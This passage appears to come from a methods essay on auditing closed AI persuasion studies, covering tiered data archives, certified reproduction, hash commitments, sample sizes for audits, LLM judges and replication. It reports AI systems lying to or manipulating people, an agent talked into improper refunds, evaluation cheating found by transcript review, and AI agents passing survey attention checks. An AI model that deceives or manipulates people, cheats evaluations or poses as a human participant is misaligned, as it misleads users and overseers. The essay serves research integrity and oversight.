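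Suppose the code-reviewer study has 9,600 conversations, and a statistician at another university doubts its figure for how often the AI lied. The researchers should already have deposited the transcripts, row-level data, code, prompts and consent forms, ideally on the day data collection ended, before anyone had a reason to change them.

Archive staff then search the deposit for things that shouldn't be there, such as passwords. *Soei* (2026), which describes a system for recording what AI coding agents do, examined the raw logs of 45 sessions and found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 16. People had typed some of these, and the agents had repeated others in their own messages. Code reviewers discussing programs with an AI could easily type passwords or keys too.

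Next, the staff give each file a risk tier. Transcripts are more useful to a manipulator if they come with outcomes, so a sensible scheme for this study might look like this:

| Tier | Material | Who may use it | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | One row per decision, without text | Anyone | Download |
| Registered | Redacted transcripts from the comparison arm | Anyone who signs the terms in their own name | Download |
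| Controlled | Persuasive transcripts without outcomes | Approved checkers | Secure room |
| Restricted | Persuasive transcripts with outcomes, and sealed prompts | Approved checkers who show that they need them | Secure room, with staff present |

To apply for the controlled tier, the statistician describes her research question, names everyone who will see the data, and gets her university to co-sign the application. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) requires roughly the same for dbGaP, its archive of genetic and health data, where a committee checks that the proposed use fits what the participants consented to. The NIH also publishes a list of approved projects, so critics can see who has been given access.

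France's secure data centre, CASD, handles confidential records from many public bodies. Usually, the body that produced the data decides whether to grant access, after hearing from a national committee on statistical confidentiality (CASD, 2025). This would work badly for persuasion transcripts, because the producer is the team whose result is in doubt. The team should be able to comment on an application but not veto it.

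The archive also needs a deadline for answering applications, say thirty days, because otherwise it could refuse one without giving a reason by never answering. It should publish how many applications it received, how long they took, and how many it refused and why. Allowing a single application for several studies would also save time. CASD lets researchers apply once for data from more than 40 producers, and 72% of the projects in its secure environment use more than one producer's data (CASD, 2025). People checking persuasion studies would often want data from more than one source too, for example to see whether an LLM judge treats two companies' models alike.

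Once the archive approves her, the statistician logs in to a machine that lets her read and analyse the files but not take them away. *The Secure Data Access Centre (CASD)* describes such a system, with remote access and strong proof of identity. ICPSR, a social science archive at the University of Michigan, offers a similar virtual room for some restricted data and a physical room for the most sensitive. A secure room protects transcripts well against someone who wants thousands of conversations to train a model, because nobody can memorise that many, but a reader can still remember one effective argument.

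Staff inspect everything that leaves the room. A table of counts is usually easy to clear, but a quotation may be harder, and the best evidence that the AI lied may be a quotation of the lie. Staff should therefore allow short quotations that a finding depends on. If they block one, the statistician should be free to say so and to describe in general terms what it showed. Staff should judge only whether the material is dangerous or identifies someone, not whether her conclusion is right.

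If a researcher breaks the rules, the archive can end her access and report her to her university, which is a threat to someone with an academic career. The archive requires an institution's signature mainly to make this threat possible. But the requirement also shuts out independent critics, so the archive should let an established researcher sponsor them. Anyone who disagrees with a refusal, a blocked quotation or a penalty should be able to appeal to people who had no part in the decision.

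### What exists for AI transcripts

Researchers set up several collections of AI evaluation records in 2025 and 2026, but most are open to everyone. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes what may be the largest, which held more than 200,000 summary results by May 2026. Contributors can attach the prompts and the model's answers to a result. After the maintainers accept a record, nobody can alter it except by adding a correction or a retraction. Each record shows whether the model's developer or someone else ran the test.

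The attached answers have already helped to expose an error. Batzner and colleagues reran some public tests and compared their results with the official ones answer by answer. On one reasoning test, a model's official score was zero because the stored answers were blank, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores. Someone who saw only the official score could not have told whether the model had done badly or its answers were missing.

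At least one collection, *L2-bench inspect-ai logs*, requires readers to agree to share contact information before they can open its records of a benchmark run on nine models. The owners can then see who is interested, but this would not stop anyone from misusing the files. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) put the code and data for *Inter-Agent Influence* online. In its experiments, AI agents tried to influence other AI agents, so there were no human participants whose privacy needed protecting. Four of the five settings alone produced more than 52,000 usable transcripts. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 3,080 persuasive conversations between people and AI. None of these is an archive where someone other than the researchers holds the transcripts and decides who may read them, and no such archive seems to exist yet for persuasion studies.

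Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that developers should release their evaluation logs by default, with redaction and gated access where needed. They read the logs of 13 models on a benchmark in which an AI plays an airline's customer service agent, and found errors in 25 of the benchmark's 50 tasks. When those 25 were removed, the share of tasks that the average model solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

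Kirgis and colleagues also looked for cases where a simulated customer talked the agent into an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Two models had similar benchmark scores, but one was about four times as likely to give in, a difference that would matter a good deal to an airline.

Readers can also learn from logs how somebody ran a test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave models internet access on a well-known coding benchmark, while other evaluators did not. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the benchmark's documentation did not clearly state a preferred set-up, so CAISI staff discovered the difference by reading transcripts that the other evaluators had posted.

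A promise of access to unpublished transcripts means little until someone tests it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists, among the threats to such trials, data that researchers report as available but others cannot obtain. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for reporting evaluations, asks anyone who withholds results to state what they offer instead, such as controlled access or a representative sample, and what limits remain. A journal could go further by having someone unconnected to the study apply for the data before the paper is published.

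### When a company decides who gets in

Many outsiders study a company's AI with the company's permission. Meta's research on the 2020 US election is the best-documented case of what that permission allows. Facebook (2020), as the company was then called, announced that it would not pay the outside academics or restrict their questions or conclusions. Two of them, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, chose the other 15. The academics and the company agreed to document their hypotheses and study plans, and the academics committed to publishing in open-access journals.

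The project also had an independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who followed the work throughout and was free to comment publicly. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) quotes him saying that changing what people saw in their feeds had not reduced polarisation during the election.

Wagner judged the studies from Meta's 2020 US election research partnership rigorous, carefully checked and trustworthy, but wrote that the project was "not a model" for future collaborations because its independence was "independence by permission" (Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* discusses this verdict with him). In a passage quoted by the University of Wisconsin-Madison, he added that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

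Both parts of the verdict can be true, because a company can leave academics entirely free to answer a question and still have decided which questions they could ask. Outsiders can only request data that they know exist. The company can also decline to take part in another such study. The observer was the most useful part of the arrangement, because without him the public would have had to rely on the participants' own account of how it went.

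An earlier partnership had a more obvious problem. Social Science One, which academics founded in 2018, arranged for researchers to study Facebook data. In September 2021, Facebook apologised to them because a dataset had left out about half of Facebook's American users, those whose political leanings the company could not determine. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, had noticed that the data did not match a report on popular posts that Facebook had just published.

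Facebook attributed the omission to a technical error, and nothing suggests that it was deliberate. But rerunning the analyses on the same data, even in a secure room, would have produced the same wrong numbers. Giglietto found the error only because he had a second source. An archive of persuasion transcripts therefore needs some record of the study that did not pass through the company.

AI companies' current programmes for outside researchers offer less than Meta did. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found that none of the programmes it examined gives long-term access that renews automatically, and that none of the commercial ones publishes its rules on what researchers may publish. Researchers who must reapply for each project have a reason not to embarrass the company. A safer arrangement would be for the company to deposit its transcripts with an independent archive before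 it knows the result, under an agreement it can't later revoke.

### Certified reproduction

Some checks don't require the sceptic to see the data. In certified reproduction, a third party reruns the researchers' code on the confidential data and vouches for the result. In France, cascad, a non-profit certification agency that works with CASD, has offered this since 2019.

Under the procedure in CASD's *Reproducibility Certification*, the researcher sends cascad the paper, the code, and a file listing the datasets and software. CASD then gives an accredited reviewer access to a virtual machine containing the code and the confidential data, but only during the certification. The reviewer tests whether the code produces the paper's tables and figures. If it does, the researcher gets a certificate, and the paper and code normally go into a public repository.

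The process takes 15 to 30 days. Cascad charges €500, and CASD pays for the secure machine the first time a project uses the service and charges €2,000 after that. CASD says that the reviewer and the researcher work in different secure environments. It reports more than 30 certifications since the pilot, which is a small number. Because the service is voluntary, the researchers who ask for a certificate are probably the ones who expect to get it.

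A certificate shows that the published numbers follow from the data and the code, but not that either is right. Invented data would pass, and so would code with a faulty filter, like the one in Google DeepMind's manipulation study, if the published numbers matched its output. The certifier of a persuasion study should therefore add two checks that an ordinary rerun omits. The certifier should rebuild the row-level file from the raw logs, because mistakes in merging and filtering can occur at that step, and compare the code with the preregistration to see whether the exclusions match those the team promised.

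Rerunning the labelling is harder when the judge is an LLM. If the judge is a commercial model, the certifier can't repeat the labelling without sending confidential transcripts to the company that runs it. A model with downloadable weights can run inside the secure room, but the second set of labels may still differ from the first because LLMs often choose their words partly at random. When Batzner and colleagues reran one test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores matched. The team should state in advance how large a difference is acceptable, for instance at most one percentage point in the overall rate of manipulative replies.

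### Sealing the files with a hash

A team can also prove that its transcripts have not changed, without showing them to anyone. It uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The slightest change to the file gives a completely different string. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" into 64 beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that give the same string.

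In a hash commitment, the team publishes the hash of its transcripts on the day data collection ends. A year later, an auditor opens the files in the secure room and hashes them again. If the two hashes match, the files are the same ones the team had when it published the first hash.

Short texts also need a secret salt, like the one behind the codes in the DebunkBot files. Otherwise anyone could hash "approve" and "reject" and see which one matches. The team keeps the salt to give to the auditor.

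Using a single hash for 9,600 conversations is also awkward, because the auditor would need all of them to check any one. A hash tree solves this. Suppose four transcripts have hashes A, B, C and D. The team hashes A and B together to get E, C and D together to get F, and E and F together to get the root, which is the only string it publishes. To prove that the third transcript was in the sealed set, the team shows the auditor that transcript, D and E. She computes C from the transcript, F from C and D, and the root from E and F. For 9,600 transcripts, she would need 14 extra strings instead of two, and still wouldn't have to see any other conversation.

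A hash can't show that the conversations took place. LaCour could have hashed his invented ratings and proved that he had not altered them since. Nor can a hash show that the set is complete, since a team could delete embarrassing conversations before hashing the rest. A team could also hash two versions and later present whichever it prefers. To prevent this, the registration should name one public place for the hash and allow only one hash.

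Numbering sessions makes deletions harder to hide. An independent server can assign participants to the two arms and number their sessions from 1 to 9,600 as they begin. If the archive then receives 9,412 transcripts, the team has to account for the 188 missing ones. *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) describes software that automates a similar check by independently rebuilding the inventory of files, comparing it with the submitted one, and failing if any item is missing. Outsiders can also compare the archive with the recruitment company's record of how many people it paid and the AI supplier's record of how many requests it answered, though the supplier's records are not independent if it is also running the study.

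Better still, somebody outside the team can keep the log. The messages pass through that person's server, which records each one as it arrives and hashes it together with the previous entry's hash. Removing or inserting an entry would change every later hash. Such a log is small and quick to verify. In the test of Soei, five months of one developer's work with AI agents produced a 15-megabyte record of this kind, which took a third of a second to verify. But Soei removes secrets before it saves anything, and an auditor would want to know what the filter had removed. A persuasion study should therefore also seal the unfiltered text and keep it in the most restricted tier.

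Even an independent log can't prove that the people typing were professional code reviewers. To check this, the auditor can ask whoever holds the participant list to contact twenty people on it at random and confirm that they took part. A few such calls would probably have stopped the canvassing study from being published.

### How many transcripts an auditor should read

Reading all 9,600 conversations at ten minutes each would take 1,600 hours. An auditor can learn a lot from a random sample if the team can't predict which conversations she will draw. She should therefore choose them after the team has sealed the files, using a random number that neither side controls, such as the result of a public lottery the following week.

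She also has to define a fault beforehand. It might be a transcript that contradicts the spreadsheet, one in which the AI ignored its instructions, or one with missing text. If a proportion *p* of all transcripts is faulty, the chance that *n* random ones contain no fault is $(1-p)^n$. She wants this chance to be no more than 5%, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

For *p* = 5%, *n* is 59. If 59 random transcripts contain no fault, she can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the whole set are faulty. To say the same about 1%, she needs 299. If she does find faults, she needs a larger sample to support the same claim:

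| Faults found | Sample needed for "under 5%" | Sample needed for "under 1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The auditor must choose the sample size and the number of faults she will tolerate before she starts. If she finds a fault in her 59 transcripts and then reads 34 more in the hope of rescuing the claim, she has given the team two chances to pass.

The calculation also assumes that she notices every fault. If she catches only 70% of them, a clean sample of 59 rules out fault rates above about 7%, rather than 5%. Some faults also come in clusters. Suppose a software error spoiled all 60 conversations of one of the 160 code reviewers. A simple random sample of 299 conversations would miss that person entirely about 15% of the time. Taking one conversation from each reviewer would be certain to include a spoiled one, and would require only 160 conversations.

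Random samples are a poor way to find rare events. If the AI threatened someone in one of every thousand conversations, an auditor would have to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding a threat. CAISI warns that spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour such as cheating, and recommends using AI to search the full set of transcripts.

### Checking the labels

Auditors can check whether files are complete mostly by comparing records, but deciding whether a reply was manipulative takes judgement. The usual safeguard is blind re-coding, in which new readers label the transcripts without knowing which experimental arm each came from, what the team expected, or how anyone else labelled it. Blinding is imperfect, since readers can often guess from a pushy reply that the AI was trying to win approval, but it keeps them from copying the original labels.

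It helps to record each reader's first answer before any discussion. In *CALLIOPE* (2026), a system for assessing students' oral answers, human assessors start from blank scores and can't see the AI's. The system ties each first rating to the hashes of the transcript and the scoring guide, and rejects a conflicting second rating. In a persuasion audit, this would stop readers from quietly revising their labels until they agreed with the paper.

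No team of readers can label every message in a large study, so somebody has to decide how far to trust an LLM judge. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a careful system. Three models read each transcript with a list of known kinds of cheating, examples of what does and doesn't count, and an "other" category for anything not on the list. Each model rates its confidence from 1 to 10 and cites the relevant messages, and CAISI counts a detection if the average rating is at least 5. CAISI's staff began with reviewers deliberately set to flag too much and removed the false alarms by hand, because they can check a false alarm in a few minutes but may never find a missed case.

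Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute also used this method on 6,390 transcripts of their own tests. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, they report finding refusals and misused tools that affected the quality of the results. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) collect advice from that institute, CAISI and several other organisations. They recommend making the judge quote the passage it relies on, because judges sometimes report content that isn't there, and testing the judge again whenever its underlying model changes. They also recommend checking a sample of what the judge did not flag, because otherwise a judge that misses half of the cases can look excellent.

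Suppose a judge flags 600 of the 9,600 conversations as containing a lie. Human readers check a random 100 of these and confirm 70, so about 420 of the 600 are probably real. They also read 299 of the 9,000 unflagged conversations and find no lies, so the judge probably missed fewer than 90. From these 399 conversations, the readers can estimate that around 420 to 510 of the 9,600 contain a lie, or 4.4% to 5.3%. The true range is a little wider because 70 out of 100 is itself an estimate.

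Google DeepMind's manipulation study shows how much the result of such a test depends on the examples. Akbulut and colleagues tested the judge that had found a manipulative cue in 8.8% of replies when nobody had asked for manipulation. It was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples that at least two outside experts had labelled, but agreed with human readers only 57.3% of the time on a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged.

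Neither figure measures the judge's accuracy on the real conversations, which presumably contain far more easy cases than the hard set and more awkward ones than the clear set. The judge does not flag replies indiscriminately. It flagged only 1.9% of them in simulated conversations where the AI was simply helping someone decide. But on the hard set, people rejected about 30% of its flags. If they rejected the same share in the real conversations, the 8.8% would fall to about 6.2%, plus whatever the judge had missed. An outsider with access to a few hundred of the real replies, both flagged and unflagged, could measure the judge's errors directly.

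The human labels are not a reliable standard either. Akbulut and colleagues had experts label a small number of the hard cases and measured agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The experts' agreement was 0.15 with the judge and −0.046 with lay readers, which is slightly worse than chance. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge has learned a more stable idea of manipulation than lay readers have. They may be right, but 0.15 is very low and comes from few examples.

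*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* describes a joint testing exercise by several governments' AI safety institutes in which automated scorers disagreed with people in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the model doing the scoring. In most risk categories, disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A scorer that works on English transcripts therefore needs a separate test before anyone uses it on conversations in India, where DeepMind recruited more than a quarter of its participants.

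Auditors can get better agreement by asking narrower questions. If they ask "Was this reply manipulative?", each reader may use a different definition of manipulation. If they ask "Did the AI mention a deadline that does not appear in the task?", readers can check the answer against the transcript and the task, and can easily spot a judge's mistakes.

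## Can a study be repeated without its transcripts?

Anyone checking closed transcripts needs someone to grant them access, but a second team can repeat the study without it. With the protocol (the full instructions for running the study), the same AI model and its own participants, the team can run new conversations and get its own result. Neither team has to see the other's transcripts. This is the best available test of whether an AI influences people as much as the first team reported. It requires a model that still exists and enough real people, and both are getting harder to find.

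### What a second team can find out

A replication collects new data, so it doesn't inherit flaws in the first team's data as a reanalysis does. If someone invented the answers, or the first team happened to recruit unusually trusting code reviewers, a second team with new participants will probably get a different result. The second team will also have its own transcripts to read. It can't tell whether the first team labelled its conversations correctly, but if the same model and prompts produce manipulation in 9% of replies at one university and 30% at another, the difference will need to be explained.

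Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) came closest to repeating a study without its transcripts in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They copied the prompt that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues, which tells the AI to concentrate on facts and evidence, and tested it on seven newer models with 19,145 new participants. They didn't need any of the earlier conversations.

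The general finding that chatbots can change people's views held up. On whether immigrants in the country illegally should qualify for in-state college tuition, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign-style video. There was less support for Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that the facts prompt was 27% more persuasive than a plain instruction to persuade. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, a gain of that size would have been about 4.4 points. The estimated difference across that experiment's two issues combined was −0.2 points, with a 95% interval from about −2.1 to 1.7.

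The average hides large differences between models. The facts prompt cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points and, in the second experiment, GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect rose from 17.4 to 20.3, though that could easily be chance. The participants were also American instead of British and discussed two issues instead of 707, which could explain some of the disagreement with the earlier study. Those changes can't explain the differences between models, because Chen and colleagues assigned people to models at random. Reanalyzing the original data couldn't have revealed these differences, because that data included none of these models.

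Repeating a study won't reveal mistakes in its protocol if both teams make them. The training code in Wen and colleagues' study of misled evaluators cut the reading passages short. A second team that ran the same code with new evaluators might well have got the same result and drawn the same wrong conclusion about ordinary training. If a supposedly faulty program actually works, both teams will also count an evaluator's correct approval as a mistake. The second team should therefore keep the design but replace some of the materials, starting with the faulty programs and the LLM judge.

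Replication doesn't entirely remove the information hazard, because the protocol includes the prompts. The first team can share the prompts under an agreement, or describe what they are for and let the second team write its own. Using new prompts tests whether the result depends on the first team's wording, but if the effect disappears, the new prompts may have been worse.

### When the model has changed or gone

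Versions of a model that share a name can behave very differently. Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o that they believed were the same size and differed only in the training OpenAI added at the end. The older version moved opinion by 8.62 points and the newer by 11.76 (a direct comparison put the gap at 3.50). The newer version's share of accurate claims was also 12.5 points lower. A second team that knew only the name "GPT-4o" could have followed the protocol perfectly, used the newer version, and reported an effect 36% larger.

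Some model names are meant to refer to different models over time. "Chat-latest" points to the newest model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI last updated it on 7 October 2026, so a methods section that gives only this name doesn't identify which model the study used.

Developers also withdraw models. A notice on OpenAI's developer forum set 14 July 2025 as the date programmers would lose access to GPT-4.5, months before *Science* published the experiments that had used it. The experiments had also used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of the AI's claims. *Deprecation notice* (2026) set 23 July 2026 as the shutdown date for that version, so a team repeating the study after then would be unable to use either model. According to OpenAI, GPT-4o itself left ChatGPT in February 2026 but remained available to programmers. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum gives 14 January 2027 as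 its shutdown date.

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models "for ongoing and comparative studies". The company retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It has promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as Anthropic exists. This keeps future replication possible but doesn't let anyone replicate a study now.

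Random variation is a less serious problem than a new version of the model, which shifts the average result. Two teams will never produce identical conversations, because participants type different things and the same model can answer the same message differently each time. Over 1,600 conversations, most of this variation averages out, and the margin of error accounts for the rest.

A model might also refuse the task. Chen and colleagues had almost no trouble with this. In their second experiment, Claude once insisted on presenting both sides, and every other chatbot argued as instructed. An AI might be less willing to defend faulty code, though. Half-hearted compliance is harder to notice than refusal. In the health experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the AI not instructed to manipulate scored only 2.8 out of 5 for knowledge, compared with 4.3 on public policy, and people found it more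 repetitive. The researchers suspect that built-in safeguards made it stick too closely to the information they supplied. Counting refusals would have missed this, so a second team should read some of its own transcripts before concluding that people resisted the AI.

| Remedy | What it preserves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Archived open weights | The exact model, for anyone, indefinitely | The best commercial models are some months ahead |
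| Frozen research access | The exact commercial model, for approved teams | The developer decides who gets in and for how long |
| Full version records | Knowledge of what has changed | They can't bring a model back |
| Several models at once | Evidence of how far the result depends on the model | Each model needs its own participants |

Research access to frozen versions would be the best remedy for commercial models, but researchers can't arrange it by themselves. They can include at least one open model in every study and archive the exact copy they used. Hackenburg and colleagues had trained most of their open models further for conversation, so downloading the original Llama or Qwen wouldn't be enough to repeat their study. A version record takes almost no work to keep and should include the model's answers to a fixed set of harmless questions. A second team can ask the same questions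 again to look for unannounced changes.

### When the people have changed

Akbulut and colleagues found that, on public policy and health, AI or cards strengthened existing views less often among participants in India than among those in Britain and the United States, but Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action or give up money. A team repeating the study in India could therefore report success or failure depending on which outcome it had named beforehand. The researchers also used different policies in each country, so the topics may account for part of the differences.

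Suitable overseers are also hard to find for a second study. There are few of them, and those who took part in the first study now know that the AI may mislead them. Others may have read about the study in the news. A smaller effect in the second study could then mean that overseers had become more careful, which would not be evidence against the first team. The second team needs new overseers and new programs, and should ideally start before the first team publishes.

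Online studies also have to worry about whether the participants are people. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that fills in surveys and passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. It was also good at guessing what researchers hoped to find. In an earlier experiment, 50% of people had supported a military strike on a country that was not a democracy and 41% a strike on one that was, a gap of 9 points. The agent produced 57% and 23%, a gap of 34. If a proportion *c* of the sample consists of such agents, then

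$$\text{measured effect} = (1-c)\times\text{human effect} + c\times\text{agent effect}$$

If 6% of participants were bots, the 9-point effect would appear to be 10.5 points, and if 41% were, it would appear to be about 19. Bots could therefore make a failed replication look successful, and two teams that recruit from the same website might get similar results because they recruited the same bots.

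In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) counted respondents who failed at least one of five tests for AI. The online failure rate was lowest on Prolific, at 6%, and highest on a version of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, at 41%. Among people who took the survey in person it was 2.4%, which does not differ significantly from Prolific's rate. Some of those who failed online may have been people who cheated rather than AI agents.

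Other researchers think the alarm is exaggerated. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study, funded by Prolific, that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and around 16% from Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial stake and had not let outsiders test its detection tool. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for Prolific, argue that the warnings are overstated. Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports evidence that many apparent bots are people abroad with poor English who want the payment. Such participants are still a problem for a persuasion study, because they can't be persuaded by arguments they don't understand.

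On this evidence, Prolific samples are probably still mostly human, but that may not last. Zhang and colleagues had an expert who knew their tests in full build an agent. The tests never caught it, but it cost $6.23 per survey to run and would have earned $1. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) found that free models on a single computer could complete surveys for the price of the electricity. All nine agents tested failed at least one check, but no check reliably caught them all. Written answers distinguished agents from people best, so the participant's half of a conversation is good evidence of whether the participant was human. Because that is usually the half researchers most need to keep private, each team should search its own transcripts for signs of AI.

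A team that recruits code reviewers through their employers can confirm who they are. *Public opinion trends in American society* similarly notes that fake respondents are almost impossible in face-to-face surveys. But a real reviewer can still paste the program into another AI. In a pilot study described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. The protocol should specify whether reviewers may use their own AI tools, and it makes sense to apply the same rule as in their normal job.

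### Why simulated participants are no substitute

A language model that plays the participant costs little and has no privacy to protect, but how often it gives in depends on its instructions and training, so it can't show how often real people would. Akbulut and colleagues used simulated participants to generate extra dialogues and told each one how informed and how resistant to be. Some had "a tendency to accept" the AI's advice. The researchers used these dialogues only to study the AI's replies. If they had used them to measure persuasion, the result would have largely reflected how resistant they had told the participants to be.

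The persuader's replies also differed between simulated and real people. When the researchers had asked for manipulation, the LLM judge found manipulative cues in 64.5% of replies to simulated people and 30.3% of replies to real people. Without that request, the figures were 22.3% and 8.8%. Part of the gap may come from the prompts, which could be more aggressive when no real person would read the replies. Simulated participants are useful for finding software bugs before a study with real people begins.

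### How to read a failed repeat

Suppose the code-reviewer study finds that a persuasive AI raises wrong approvals by 10 points. Two years later, a second team of the same size, with a newer model and different reviewers, finds a rise of 2 points, which is not significant (95% interval about −4 to 8). The difference between the two results is 8 points, with an interval from −1 to 17, so the studies may not disagree, and the second is not clearly a failed replication.

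To avoid arguing about this afterwards, the second team should state in advance the smallest effect that would still matter. An organisation might decide that it would change its procedures if the AI got five more faulty programs in every hundred approved. The rule could then be:

| 95% interval for the rise in wrong approvals | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Wholly above 5 points | The AI causes a rise that matters |
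| Wholly above zero, but includes 5 | The AI has an effect, which may be too small to matter |
| Wholly below 5 | A rise that matters is ruled out for this model and these reviewers |
| Includes both zero and 5 | Inconclusive |

Under this rule, the 2-point result is inconclusive. The team would need about 240 reviewers per arm, three times as many as in the first study, to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point rise if the AI had no effect. With that many reviewers, a 1-point result would have an interval from −2.5 to 4.5. This would rule out a rise large enough to matter, and the result would also differ significantly from the original 10-point result.

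If the repeat study gets a different result, an archived open model can help explain why, provided both teams test it alongside the commercial one. Suppose the open model raised wrong approvals by 6 points in the first study. If it still does so in the second, while the newer commercial model has almost no effect, the reviewers are probably as persuadable as before and the change of commercial model is the likely explanation. If the open model's effect has vanished too, then the reviewers, the programs or the times have changed, or the first result was wrong.

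For an organisation deciding whether to rely on its reviewers today, the result with the current model matters more than whether the first team was right about a model that is no longer available.

### A study at six sites

Few universities could recruit 480 code reviewers, but six sites could recruit 80 each. They would register one protocol, use exactly the same model version, and start in the same month so that news from one site didn't warn reviewers at the others. Each site would keep its own transcripts and send the coordinator only its estimate, the standard error, and counts of refusals, exclusions and manipulative replies. The 4,800 conversations in which the AI argued for a faulty program would never be stored in one place, which would make them harder to steal and less useful for training a manipulative model.

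The coordinator then takes a weighted average of the sites' estimates:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum w_i\hat\theta_i}{\sum w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^2+\tau^2}$$

Here $\hat\theta_i$ is the rise in wrong approvals at site *i*, $s_i$ is its standard error, and *τ* measures how much the true effect varies between sites. Chen and colleagues combined results across issues this way. They had registered a simpler method that assumes a single true effect, but they disclosed the change and found it made little difference.

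Suppose the six sites find rises of 14, 3, 9, 12, 6 and 10 points, each with a standard error of 4.7. Six sites with the same true effect would vary at least this much more often than not, so the usual estimate of *τ* is zero, and the 3-point result does not show that its site failed to replicate the others. The combined estimate is 9 points, with an interval from 5.2 to 12.8. That interval is wholly above the 5-point threshold, although only one site's interval excludes zero by a comfortable margin.

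Six sites are too few to prove that *τ*, the between-site standard deviation, is zero. If it were 5 points, the interval would widen from about ±3.8 points to ±5.5. Adding six more sites of the same size would narrow it to ±3.9, slightly better than the ±4.0 from unlimited reviewers at the original six. Recruiting a modest number of reviewers at each of many sites is therefore better than recruiting a very large number at a few.

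All six sites would still share any mistake in the protocol. To look for such a mistake, three sites could use a common set of faulty programs while the other three each wrote their own. Comparing the two groups would give only a rough estimate, with an interval of about 7.5 points either way, but it would have a reasonable chance of revealing a mistake large enough to have produced the whole 9-point result.

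## What does it add when believers and sceptics run the study together?

Sites that use the same protocol repeat its mistakes, and people who like a study's conclusion are less likely to notice them. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who expect opposite results design and run one study together. They seldom change their minds, but when a study's transcripts are closed, at least one person who would have been glad to find a fault could have read them. That would make the study much more credible if the sceptics really are sceptical and free to say what they found, but would add little otherwise.

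### Writing down what would count against you

In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman traced his interest in the method to a disagreement with his wife, Anne Treisman, about the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment, get her to agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory, and then get that result. Within minutes she would explain why it fitted her theory. When she designed a test of his view, he did the same. Kahneman called this the "15 IQ point benefit". Before an experiment, it is hard to see how your theory could be consistent with a result it doesn't predict, so you concede that it couldn't. Once you know the result, you can work backwards to a slightly different theory that allows it.

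*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) includes a protocol that makes this harder to do unnoticed. The two sides agree on a first experiment, name results that would change their minds at least somewhat, and say how they would interpret results they don't expect. An arbiter both sides trust records all this, settles disputes and controls the data. Everyone accepts beforehand that the first experiment will be inconclusive, and each side may propose one more. The two sides publish a single article, with separate comments of a fixed length if they still disagree. If one side stops cooperating, the arbiter may publish with the other, and the article must report what happened.

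Mellers and her co-authors presented the method as new. A few months later they published an *Erratum* (2001), because Edwin Locke had told them that he and two "antagonists" had already done something similar.

### The record so far

The 2001 paper was about Linda, an imaginary woman whom Kahneman and Amos Tversky had described as outspoken and concerned with social justice. Most people judge her more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. Ralph Hertwig argued that the error disappears when people estimate numbers of women instead of probabilities, provided the wording is clear. "Bank tellers and active feminists" might mean everyone in either group, so he proposed "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". Kahneman predicted that people would still make the error.

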